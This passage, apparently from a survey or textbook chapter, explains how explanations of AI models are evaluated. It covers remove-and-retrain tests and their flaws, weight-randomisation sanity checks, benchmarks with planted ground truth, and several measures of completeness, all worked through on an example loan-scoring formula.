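On the loan data, this ranks the features correctly as long as they are independent. If the bank trains a new model without low income to predict the same scores, the model can reach an R-squared of at most 0.30. The limit is 0.76 without the missed payment, 0.95 without the short history, and 0.97 without the recent move.

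If missed payments and recent moves always coincide, however, a new model without the missed payment gives the recent move all 4 points, and R-squared stays at 1. It falls to 0.63 only when both features are removed. ROAR would therefore rate the missed payment as unimportant, although the bank's formula adds 3 points for it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it is part of why they test several levels of removal. Accuracy should drop sharply once all copies of the information are removed.

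The loan example also shows that ROAR never tests the model whose explanation is in question. *GANMEX* (2020) describes its result as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the twelve uninformative features were removed, which they took as proof that the ordinary deletion test is misleading. With ROAR, accuracy did not fall until the informative features started to go. But all 16 features contain noise from a shared source, and a fitted linear model will use the twelve to cancel that noise out of the other four. The ordinary test therefore correctly showed that the original model relied on the twelve features, while ROAR correctly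 showed that they carried no information about the answer.

The other drawback is the amount of training required. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 attribution methods on three datasets, both removing and keeping the top-ranked pixels. They needed 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and left out ImageNet because 120 training runs on it were too many.

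Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input) and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level, which caused some alarm at the time. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute attributions for several noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares and VarGrad takes their variance. Later work has cast doubt on whether these scores reflect only the quality of the explanations.

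### Class information in the shape of the holes

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained network gains an extra clue, the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how much this clue can matter with the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR paints over the object. The retrained network can use the position of the paint to answer correctly, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

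Mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another, makes this precise. Let C be the class, M the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ the picture after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

where the vertical bar means "given". The left side governs how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the evaluator wants to measure, the information left in the remaining pixels once the mask is known.

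In the left-or-right example, both sides are equally common, so the class carries 1 bit of information. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels add no information about the class beyond what is in the mask, so the first term is 0. The mask alone determines the class, so the second term is 1. If the fill is a fixed colour, anyone can see the mask's shape in the picture, so the mask adds no further information and the third term is 0. The total is then 1 bit, and accuracy does not fall. If the fill made the hole undetectable, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, which is the correct result.

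On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the whole pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), disguises the missing pixels. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them together, and then adds a little noise. To check the effect, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different procedures and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

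| Rankings compared | Fixed fill value | Fill from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a fixed fill value, the methods' ranking under one removal order did not predict their ranking under the other. The better fill removed much of this inconsistency. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, which cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

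The method depends on neighbouring pixels being alike (on CIFAR-10 their correlation is 0.89), but the entries in a loan application have no such neighbours. An evaluator could instead estimate a missing entry from the applicant's other features. If missed payments and recent moves always coincide, though, the estimate restores the original value, so the score doesn't change and the missed payment again appears unimportant.

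### A preference for blurred maps

Consistent rankings can still all have the same flaw. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) looked for such a flaw in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the model, and any improvement in the score must come from something else.

Nine kinds of map were scored before and after smoothing, on three image datasets and at three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons for each score. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Another smoothing operation, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, improved them in 74 and 76. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, and some of the differences were small.

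Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed half of each picture, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither method used a model to choose what to remove. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. When 90% of each picture was removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. A network can reconstruct much of a picture from the scattered pixels that remain, but not what was behind a large rectangle.

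The shape of the masks may also explain part of the gap between methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the methods that did worse than random removed pixels spread more widely over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already hinted at this effect. Its method scored slightly below two others whose maps were smoother, and the gap closed after smoothing.

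An evaluator who uses ROAR or ROAD should therefore blur all the maps by the same amount and check whether the ranking holds. If a method loses its lead, that lead came only from its smoother map. A blurred map is not necessarily a worse explanation, though.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which an explanation with no information about the model gets the best ROAR score. Each input has two yes/no features, each decided by a coin toss, and the right answer is always the value of the first. One explainer correctly reports which feature a model relies on, and half the time this is the second. Removing the second feature doesn't hide the answer, because the first still gives it, so this explainer gets a mediocre score. An explainer that ignores the model and always picks the first feature gets a perfect score.

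### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the existing network instead of leaving it unchanged or retraining it from scratch. The fine-tuning uses inputs with random parts masked, so that masked inputs are no longer unlike the network's training data when the evaluator runs the removal test. Because the masks are random, the network can't learn to predict the class from the masks themselves. The masks also don't depend on any explanation, so one round of fine-tuning can work for every attribution method in the comparison, whereas ROAR requires a new network for each method and removal level.

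According to *F-Fidelity*, its fine-tuning procedure assessed explanations better than earlier measures did on several kinds of data. The procedure requires access to the network's weights and to training data, and the paper leaves some problems to future work, including fine-tuning with limited data. The fine-tuned network also differs somewhat from the one in use, because training on inputs with missing parts rewards a network for spreading its reliance over more features. A bank that wants to explain its deployed model should therefore check that the fine-tuned copy gives real applicants the same scores.

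### Randomising the model's weights

The checks so far concern the removal procedure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check on the explanation method itself. The evaluator replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend on what the network learned. For example, an edge-detecting filter produces a plausible heatmap for any picture, but it fails this test because it doesn't use the network's weights. A companion test randomises the training labels instead.

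The randomisation test takes little compute and catches a fault that removal tests can miss, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The misordered attribution for the loan applicant, (1, 1, 3, 5), is the Shapley attribution in reverse order. A method that always reversed the Shapley values would give a different result whenever the model's weights changed, so it would pass the test on every model even though its explanations would be wrong for nearly all of them.

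A method that fails the test by giving similar explanations for two different models may still be correct. If two loan models both give low income the most weight, correct explanations of them should look alike. An untrained image network may still respond more strongly to a bright object than to empty sky, in which case a correct heatmap for it will resemble the trained network's. The test should compare how much the explanation changes with how much the model's behaviour changes, but the usual score measures only the change in the explanation.

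Averaging the test's results across networks can also hide a problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports the average rank correlation between attributions for the original and the randomised network, where a value near 0 is a pass. The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, averages 0.051 over four networks, but the individual values are 0.091, −0.096, 0.182 and 0.029, so the positive and negative ones partly cancel. The average of −0.082 for Grad-CAM++, a heatmap method, includes 0.240 on one network and −0.485 on another. A strong negative correlation means that the new heatmap is close to a reversal of the old one, so the two are not independent. Evaluators should average the absolute values or report each network separately.

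### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of explanations can be unreliable even if nothing is wrong with the explanations. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) compared several measures based on removing features without retraining the model and, according to Rong and colleagues, found alarmingly low agreement among them. The results depended on the value that replaced the removed features, the number of removal steps and whether the most or least relevant features were removed first.

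Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness outside images in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. They reviewed 65 papers and point to findings that results on tabular data often change with the evaluation settings, so a score may reflect the test more than the explanation.

Disagreement isn't always a fault, however. Deletion and insertion disagreed about the loan applicant because they test different claims, and Rong and colleagues likewise doubt that the two removal orders should agree perfectly. A ranking is suspect when it changes even though the claim is the same and only an incidental setting differs, such as whether missing pixels are filled with grey or black. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the test with two or three fill values and on two halves of the data.

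Hedström and colleagues found faithfulness correlation unreliable using a tool called MetaQuantus. It tests whether a measure's results stay nearly the same under slight noise and change clearly under a disturbance large enough to ruin an explanation. The second test is necessary because a measure that always returned the same number would pass the first.

In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa applies the second idea to his own measure. He starts from the correct explanation, damages it in controlled steps by deleting true features, adding false ones or scrambling their order, and checks that the score falls steadily as the damage increases. Faithfulness correlation would fail this check if the damage were adding the same number to every attribution, because the score would not change.

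### Planted ground truth

Researchers need a correct explanation before they can damage it. They can get one by generating the data from a known rule, so that they know which features determine each answer.

In *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021) trained a classifier on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms and explained its output with LIME and SHAP. The two methods named different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, or 39%, and the dataset can't show which method was right.

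Yalcin and colleagues therefore generated strings of symbols from a small grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings. A string counts as positive if the grammar used a certain rule more than a set number of times, and the symbols that rule produced are the correct explanation. In one of their examples, the string 11000000 consists of the pairs 11, 00, 00 and 00. The grammar used the rule that produces 00 three times, above the limit of two, so the string is positive and the six zeros are the correct explanation. An explanation's score is the share of its symbols that are in the correct explanation. Because the decisive symbols appear in different places in different strings, a method can't succeed by always pointing to the same position.

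SHAP gave more accurate explanations than LIME in these experiments. Explanation accuracy fell as the grammar grew more complex and rose with the accuracy of the classifier. This last result bears on the main objection to planted ground truth, which is that the model may have learned something other than the rule that describes the data. A correct explanation of such a model will not match the rule and will score poorly. Yalcin and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring explanations only for strings that the classifier got right.

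A model can give the right answers without using the planted rule. If a researcher generates loan data in which missed payments and recent moves coincide, the network may learn a substitute formula that ignores missed payments. The benchmark would then count an attribution of zero for missed payments as an error, even though it describes the network correctly. The researcher can prevent this by making the features independent, and can test for it by changing one planted feature at a time and checking whether the model's output changes as the rule predicts.

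The objection applies more strongly to Moustafa's benchmark. He generated 4,082 datasets by combining twelve kinds of rule, trained a standard model on each, and picked eleven datasets ranging from those the model predicted worst to those it predicted best. On the worst-predicted datasets, the model has by definition learned the least about the planted rules, so a low score there may be due to the model. The overall score also gives more weight to the more complex datasets, which the model presumably predicts worst.

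A stricter design also builds the rule into the model. The evaluator explains a model whose workings are visible, such as a regression, a small decision tree or the loan formula, and compares the explanation with those workings. This fully answers the objection, but an explanation method that works on a simple model may still fail on a large neural network.

Even when the model is fully known, there may be more than one correct attribution. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) proposes a method that reports how each feature contributes over its whole range and keeps interactions separate. For the loan applicant, such a method would report contributions of 4, 3, 0 and 1, plus 2 for the interaction, while the Shapley values are 5, 3, 1 and 1. Both results are consistent with the formula, but the Shapley values will score lower on a benchmark that uses the separate contributions as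 ground truth, because they follow a different convention.

On a synthetic benchmark with known contribution functions, Caicedo and colleagues report a score of 0.989 for their method, 0.966 for a version of SHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. The benchmark favors the kind of output their method was built to produce, and they say that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods.

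### Optimising the measure directly

If a high score on insertion and deletion curves meant a good explanation, we could explain a model by searching for the attribution with the best curves. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM. They train a second network to read the image classifier's internal signals and rank the pixels. At each training step, they draw a random number k, keep only the k top-ranked pixels, and adjust the second network to keep the classifier's probability for its original answer high. The average of this probability over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve.

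Møller and colleagues measure faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a higher score is better. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ra-NEM beat eight other methods on three of four networks.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

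Ra-NEM is also fast, taking about 0.004 seconds compared with 12.8 for RISE, after roughly 12 to 16 minutes of training per network. However, it came only fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because it predicts a ranking in one step, without testing anything on the given image, and so sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

The choice of perturbation changed the scores considerably. The first three rows below use one perturbation for both curves on ConvNeXt. The last row, from the main comparison on the same network, uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

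| Perturbation | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Zeros and blur | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |

Ra-NEM ranks first in every row, but its lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur. Møller and colleagues conclude from the single perturbations that the scores are sensitive to the choice of perturbation but the ranking appears stable. However, RISE beats Integrated Gradients with each single perturbation and loses to it with the mixture in the last row. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, this casts doubt on the stability of the ranking.

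A method trained to do well on a measure will usually do well on it, so the measure is no longer independent evidence about that method. Ra-NEM was trained with noise, zeros and blur, the same three perturbations used in the evaluation. Testing it on new photographs rules out memorisation but does not make the measure independent. Optimisation also makes unfamiliar inputs a more serious problem. A search for pixels that keep the classifier's probability high on a blurred background may find patterns that the classifier responds to there, even if it did not use them in the original photograph.

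Møller and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. Ra-NEM needs to remove fewer pixels than RISE to change ResNet50's prediction (16.8% against 24.2%), and its maps change little when the input changes slightly. But the first result comes from another deletion test that sets pixels to zero, and the second measures stability, which an explanation can have without being correct. Infidelity would in principle be an independent test, but it doesn't apply to Ra-NEM, whose scores rank the pixels without giving the size of each pixel's effect.

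A test with planted ground truth would be more informative here. Yeh and colleagues' two classifiers, one trained to rely on the picture and the other on the caption, would suit this because the evaluator knows which half of the image each one uses, and Ra-NEM's training does not reward it for identifying that half.

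## Measuring completeness

An explanation of the loan applicant's score can be incomplete in four ways. Its numbers may account for only 8 of the 10 points, a reader may be unable to work out the score from it, it may apply to very few other applicants, or it may leave out a feature that the model uses. Researchers use "completeness" for the absence of each of these faults. Each fault needs its own measure, because an explanation can be free of one and still have the others.

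### Attributions that add up to the score

Sum-completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline:

Σ φ(i) = f(x) − f(baseline)

Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017, called this property completeness. Shapley values have it too, under the name efficiency. To measure it, the evaluator adds up the attributions and compares the total with the difference in output. If the baseline is a population rather than a single case, the average output over that population serves as the baseline output.

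For the loan applicant, the difference is 10. The Shapley attribution adds up to 10, so it passes. Three others fail: the shortened attribution adds up to 8 because it omits two features, one-at-a-time removal to 12 because it counts an interaction twice, and the halved attribution to 5 because its scale is wrong. But the misordered attribution also adds up to 10, so it passes, although it did worst of the five when we removed pairs of features.

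The test is weak because it is a single equation. It leaves three of the four numbers free, or 49,999 for an image with 50,000 pixels. An attribution that gave all 10 points to the recent move would pass, and so would any attribution with a positive total after rescaling. Dividing the one-at-a-time attribution by 1.2 reduces its total from 12 to 10, but its predictions for removing single features, which were all exact before, become inaccurate.

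Measuring completeness doesn't help evaluate a method that guarantees its attributions add up to the required total. Sarpong and Commey describe such a property as a theorem about the method that doesn't depend on any dataset or architecture. Exact Shapley attributions, for example, always have a gap of zero, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Software usually approximates these methods, by sampling or by replacing an integral with a finite sum, and the gap is then a useful check on the calculation.

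For some methods, the sum of the scores has no meaning. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that scores the internal parts of a language model, and these scores matter only relative to one another. Adding the same constant to every score changes the sum without changing anything the method computes, so an evaluator could produce any total.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with all sixteen possible applicants, whose average score is 4.5, instead of with an applicant who has none of the four features. That leaves 5.5 points to explain, and the Shapley values become (2.75, 1.5, 0.75, 0.5). The original Shapley attribution misses this new total by 4.5 points, while the halved one misses it by only 0.5. A sum-completeness figure should therefore be reported with its baseline.

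### What a sum-complete attribution leaves open

An applicant who learns that debt added 5 points to the score will probably conclude that paying off some debt would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than a guess if the attribution comes from a method that is both sum-complete (which the paper calls "complete") and linear. A method is linear in the paper's sense if, for any model without interactions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get in a model containing it alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

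We can see the problem by adding a numeric debt feature to the loan model. The applicant owes 20 thousand, and the baseline is no debt. Consider two ways in which the model might turn debt into points:

- In the rising model, debt adds nothing up to 15 thousand and then one point per thousand, so a debt of 20 thousand adds 5 points.
- In the falling model, the points rise steadily to 10 at a debt of 15 thousand and then fall by one per thousand, so a debt of 20 thousand again adds 5 points.

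Debt doesn't interact with the other features, so linearity lets us consider it alone. Completeness then requires its attribution to equal the points for a debt of 20 thousand minus the points for no debt, which is 5 in both models. But paying off one thousand of the debt lowers the score in the rising model and raises it in the falling one.

Conversely, debt can get an attribution of 0 even though every thousand near the applicant's own debt changes the score by a point. This would happen with a third model that matches the rising one above 15 thousand but also adds 5 points for having no debt, an extra that shrinks to zero by the time debt reaches 15 thousand.

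Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values.) The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a rich class, which must include models that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Standard neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

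The inference task is a choice between two hypotheses about how the output changes near the input, such as "it rises with debt" and "it falls with debt". The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

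specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing already reaches the limit, since tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and always rejecting the first hypothesis gives 0 and 1. The proof generalises the debt example by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. Such a model exists because changing a model far from the input can give the attribution any value.

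A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered one-feature models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable range of baselines, between 25% and 50% of these models have an attribution whose sign doesn't match the direction in which the output is changing.

The experiments used five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, explained 20 test examples per network, and checked the inferences by varying one feature at a time. One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to say whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which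 averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better on images.

The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the properties it names, but a particular use of their results fails. In both the rising and the falling model, the attribution of 5 points correctly describes how a debt of 20 thousand compares with no debt, but it is a poor guide to what happens at 19 thousand.

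The theorem also doesn't apply to users who know more about the model or can run it. If the model is linear, the attributions describe its behaviour exactly. The original loan model has four yes/no features, so it doesn't meet the first assumption. Anyone who can query the bank's model can tell the rising version from the falling one by entering a debt of 19 thousand.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing and calculate how many evaluations it takes for models whose output can't change too steeply. Testing whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The same formula gives five evaluations for a single feature, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features the evaluator varies together.

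The appendix to *Matryoshka attribution* shows that the method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This isn't evidence that the method's scores support inferences about local behaviour, which needs a separate test.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extends the negative result and suggests a way around it. The paper starts with the set of all models that the user considers possible. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one than the model's output alone does, where a set's complexity is its capacity to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

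Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such facts, or guarantee that an explanation holds over a region around the input. If the bank guaranteed that the score never falls as debt rises, the applicant could rule out the falling model, but still couldn't tell from the attribution how much one thousand matters.

### Completeness against local sensitivity

Two definitions of importance conflict in the debt example. A feature is important under the first if it accounts for much of the output, and under the second if a small change to it would alter the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that no attribution method can satisfy both in general.

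Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more loosely than as a sum. They call an attribution method complete if some fixed function can recover the model's output from the attribution and the input. Their condition for local sensitivity, weak dependence, applies to piecewise-linear models and requires the attribution to stay the same as long as the input stays within one linear piece. The two conditions conflict because a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant term, while an attribution has only D numbers to describe them.

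Their example for Integrated Gradients can be checked by hand. A model has two inputs and returns x1 + 3x2 if both are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions for three input points are as follows.

| Input | Output | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

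The attributions in each row add up to the output. All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, yet x2 has the larger attribution in the first row and the two are equal in the second. This happens because the straight path from the baseline first crosses the region where the output is more sensitive to x2, and the attributions include its effect there.

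Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by giving attributions to the network's internal constants as well as to its inputs. These "full gradients" recover the output exactly and also reflect local sensitivity, but they far outnumber the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore have to merge them to produce a heatmap, which they describe as approximate.

### Recovering the output from the explanation

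The looser definition changes which of the loan attributions count as complete. A method that always halves the Shapley values is complete, because doubling the sum recovers the difference in score. A method that always reverses their order is also complete.

One-at-a-time removal is not complete. For an applicant with all four features, the model 2x1x3 gives a score of 2, and the model 2x1 + 2x3 gives 4. Removing either low income or the short history lowers both scores by 2, so both models get the attribution (2, 0, 2, 0). No function could recover both scores from the same attribution and input.

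For surrogates and rules, the measures of recovery are fidelity and R-squared, and for a selection of features it is sufficiency. Explanations in terms of concepts need another measure, because a list such as "striped wings, forked tail" gives no output of its own. Yeh and colleagues proposed one in 2020, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They split the model into lower layers, which turn an image into internal signals, and upper layers h, which turn these signals into a class. For each image x, the concepts give a short list of scores c(x). A mapping g, trained for the purpose, converts these scores back into internal signals, and the upper layers finish the classification:

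completeness = [ max over g of P( h(g(c(x))) = y ) − a ] / [ P( f(x) = y ) − a ]

Here y is the correct class, P is the share of test images, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. If the model classifies 90% of bird pictures correctly, predictions from the concepts alone are correct for 82%, and guessing is correct for 50%, the completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they match the model's accuracy.

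Preserving accuracy is a weaker condition than preserving the model's answers. Nauta and colleagues object in general to comparing accuracies, because it ignores whether the explanation and the model get the same cases wrong. With two classes, if the model and its reconstruction each misclassified a different tenth of the pictures, the completeness would be 1, but the two would agree on only 80% of them. Replacing y with the model's own answer f(x) would fix this. The choice of g also matters, since a trained mapping may extract information from the concept scores that a person reading them would miss.

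An explanation can let a reader recover the model's output perfectly and still tell them nothing about how the model produced it. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the output, such as "The applicant's score is 10."

### The share of cases an explanation covers

Coverage is easiest to define for rules. An anchor, a type of explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a rule that the input satisfies and that usually leads to the same decision. Günther and colleagues give its two measurements as probabilities:

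coverage(R) = P( a case satisfies R )

precision(R) = P( the model's decision is the same as for the input, given that the case satisfies R )

Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores 7 or more, which is five of the sixteen possible applicants. The rule "low income and a missed payment" applies to four of them, and the bank refuses all four, so its coverage is 25% and its precision is 100%. Dropping the second condition doubles coverage to 50%, but the bank refuses only five of these eight applicants, so precision falls to 62.5%.

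Coverage depends on which cases the evaluator counts. Adding a second rule, "low income, a short history and a recent move", gives a rule set that covers five of the sixteen applicants, or 31%. But these are the only five that the bank refuses, so the set covers 100% of refusals. The figures are also calculated as if all sixteen types of applicant were equally common. If only 3% of real applicants have both a low income and a missed payment, the first rule covers only 3% of real applicants.

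High coverage is easy to get if precision doesn't count. The single rule "the bank approves everyone" applies to all sixteen applicants and is correct for eleven of them. Any rule set that ends with a default ("otherwise, approve") also has full coverage, so the evaluator should report how many cases reach the default.

Nauta and colleagues describe the coverage of a set of rules as the share of test cases that at least one rule classifies. Dembinsky and colleagues use the term in a narrower sense, in which a method that finds a separate anchor for each applicant has full coverage, even if each rule applies to only a few people.

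### Naming every factor the model uses

Reasoning-completeness concerns how much of the model's internal workings an explanation reveals. Nauta and colleagues describe a range from an explanation that reveals every operation and parameter to a surrogate trained only to reproduce the model's outputs. They report that researchers often judge this property only qualitatively when choosing a type of explanation.

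When the model is known, completeness can be measured by counting how many of its features an explanation includes. The loan formula uses four features. The Shapley attribution gives a non-zero value to all four, the surrogate 5x1 + 3x2 + x4 includes three, and the shortened attribution and the rule about low income and missed payments each include two. This count doesn't measure whether an explanation shows how the features combine. For example, the Shapley values (5, 3, 1, 1) don't show that a short history matters only together with a low income. Nauta and colleagues note the same limit for tests on artificial data, which can show whether an explanation finds the right features but not necessarily whether it captures how the model combines them.

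A non-zero attribution isn't a reliable sign that the model uses a feature. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for some classifiers, SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score. It counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that fixes the decision. For the applicant with all four features and a cut-off of 7, the minimal sets are {low income, missed payment} and {low income, short history, recent move}, so all four features are relevant. Yet the Shapley value of the short history is zero if the baseline is an applicant who also has a short history.

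The evaluator also has to specify which output the list should explain. If the bank lowers the cut-off to 4, it refuses every applicant with a low income whatever their credit history, and a short history doesn't change the decision for anyone else. A short history still changes the score, so a complete explanation of the score has to include it, but an explanation of the decision is better without it.

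With a black-box model, the evaluator can change the features that the explanation leaves out. If the output changes, the explanation is incomplete. The evaluator has to try this on different kinds of applicant, because a feature may affect only some of them. If a loan model uses credit history only for applicants with low incomes, changing it for anyone else would not affect the score.

Collinear features add a difficulty that better testing can't remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result applies to rankings, not sums. Its proof relies on equally good models that use the features differently, like the bank's original and substitute formulas when missed payments and recent moves always coincided. If retraining replaced one model with the other, a faithful list of factors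 would change.

### Whether completeness is separate from correctness

Dembinsky and colleagues combine completeness and correctness (whether the explanation is true to the model) into fidelity, although they accept that the two differ. They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or includes an irrelevant one. Nauta and colleagues keep the two properties separate. A heatmap that marks one relevant pixel may be correct but incomplete, while one that marks the whole picture is complete but probably wrong about how much each pixel matters.

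We use the loan attributions as a test. The last column repeats the mean squared error of their forecasts when we removed pairs of features. "Recoverable" refers to the method that produced each attribution.

| Attribution | Sum (target 10) | Score recoverable | Features named | Error on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 10 | Yes | 4 | 0.67 |
| Shortened | 8 | No | 2 | 3.33 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 12 | No | 4 | 0.67 |
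| Halved Shapley | 5 | Yes | 4 | 11.17 |
| Misordered | 10 | Yes | 4 | 14.00 |

The misordered attribution scores perfectly in all three completeness columns but has the highest error. One-at-a-time removal fails two of the three and ties for the lowest error. On these measures, an attribution can clearly have either completeness or correctness without the other.

The shortened attribution is harder to classify. It keeps two of the Shapley attribution's values unchanged, but its error is five times as large, entirely because of what it leaves out. Squared error is a test of correctness, yet here it increased because of an omission. This fits Dembinsky and colleagues' doubt that evaluators can measure correctness and completeness separately.

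We can separate inaccuracy from incompleteness by testing the shortened attribution only on the features it includes. Removing low income lowers the score by 6, removing the missed payment lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 9. The full and shortened attributions both predict drops of 5, 3 and 8. They are equally accurate on these features, so the 2 points missing from the shortened attribution affect only its completeness.

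This works only if a zero means that the attribution gives no information about the feature. If the loan officer reads it as "no effect", the shortened attribution contains two errors, because removing the short history lowers the score by 2 and removing the recent move lowers it by 1. Each omission is then also an error, so the two can't be measured separately. How to settle the dispute therefore depends partly on the form of the explanation. A heatmap has a value for every pixel, and viewers will naturally assume that the model ignored a blank area. A rule applies only to applicants who satisfy it, so its precision and coverage measure different things.

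Nauta and colleagues' classification gives some support to merging the two properties, since they list incremental deletion and tests against a known model as evidence about both. But they insist that agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's is evidence of completeness alone. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all the data and arbitrarily different explanations.

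The bank's substitute formula ignored missed payments but matched every score in the bank's data, so it had perfect output-completeness without being a correct account of the original formula. When an evaluator can test both output-completeness and correctness, as with a rule or a known model, reporting them separately is more useful. For an attribution, the evaluator should first state whether a zero means "no effect" or "not reported".

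## Measuring complexity and the burden on the reader

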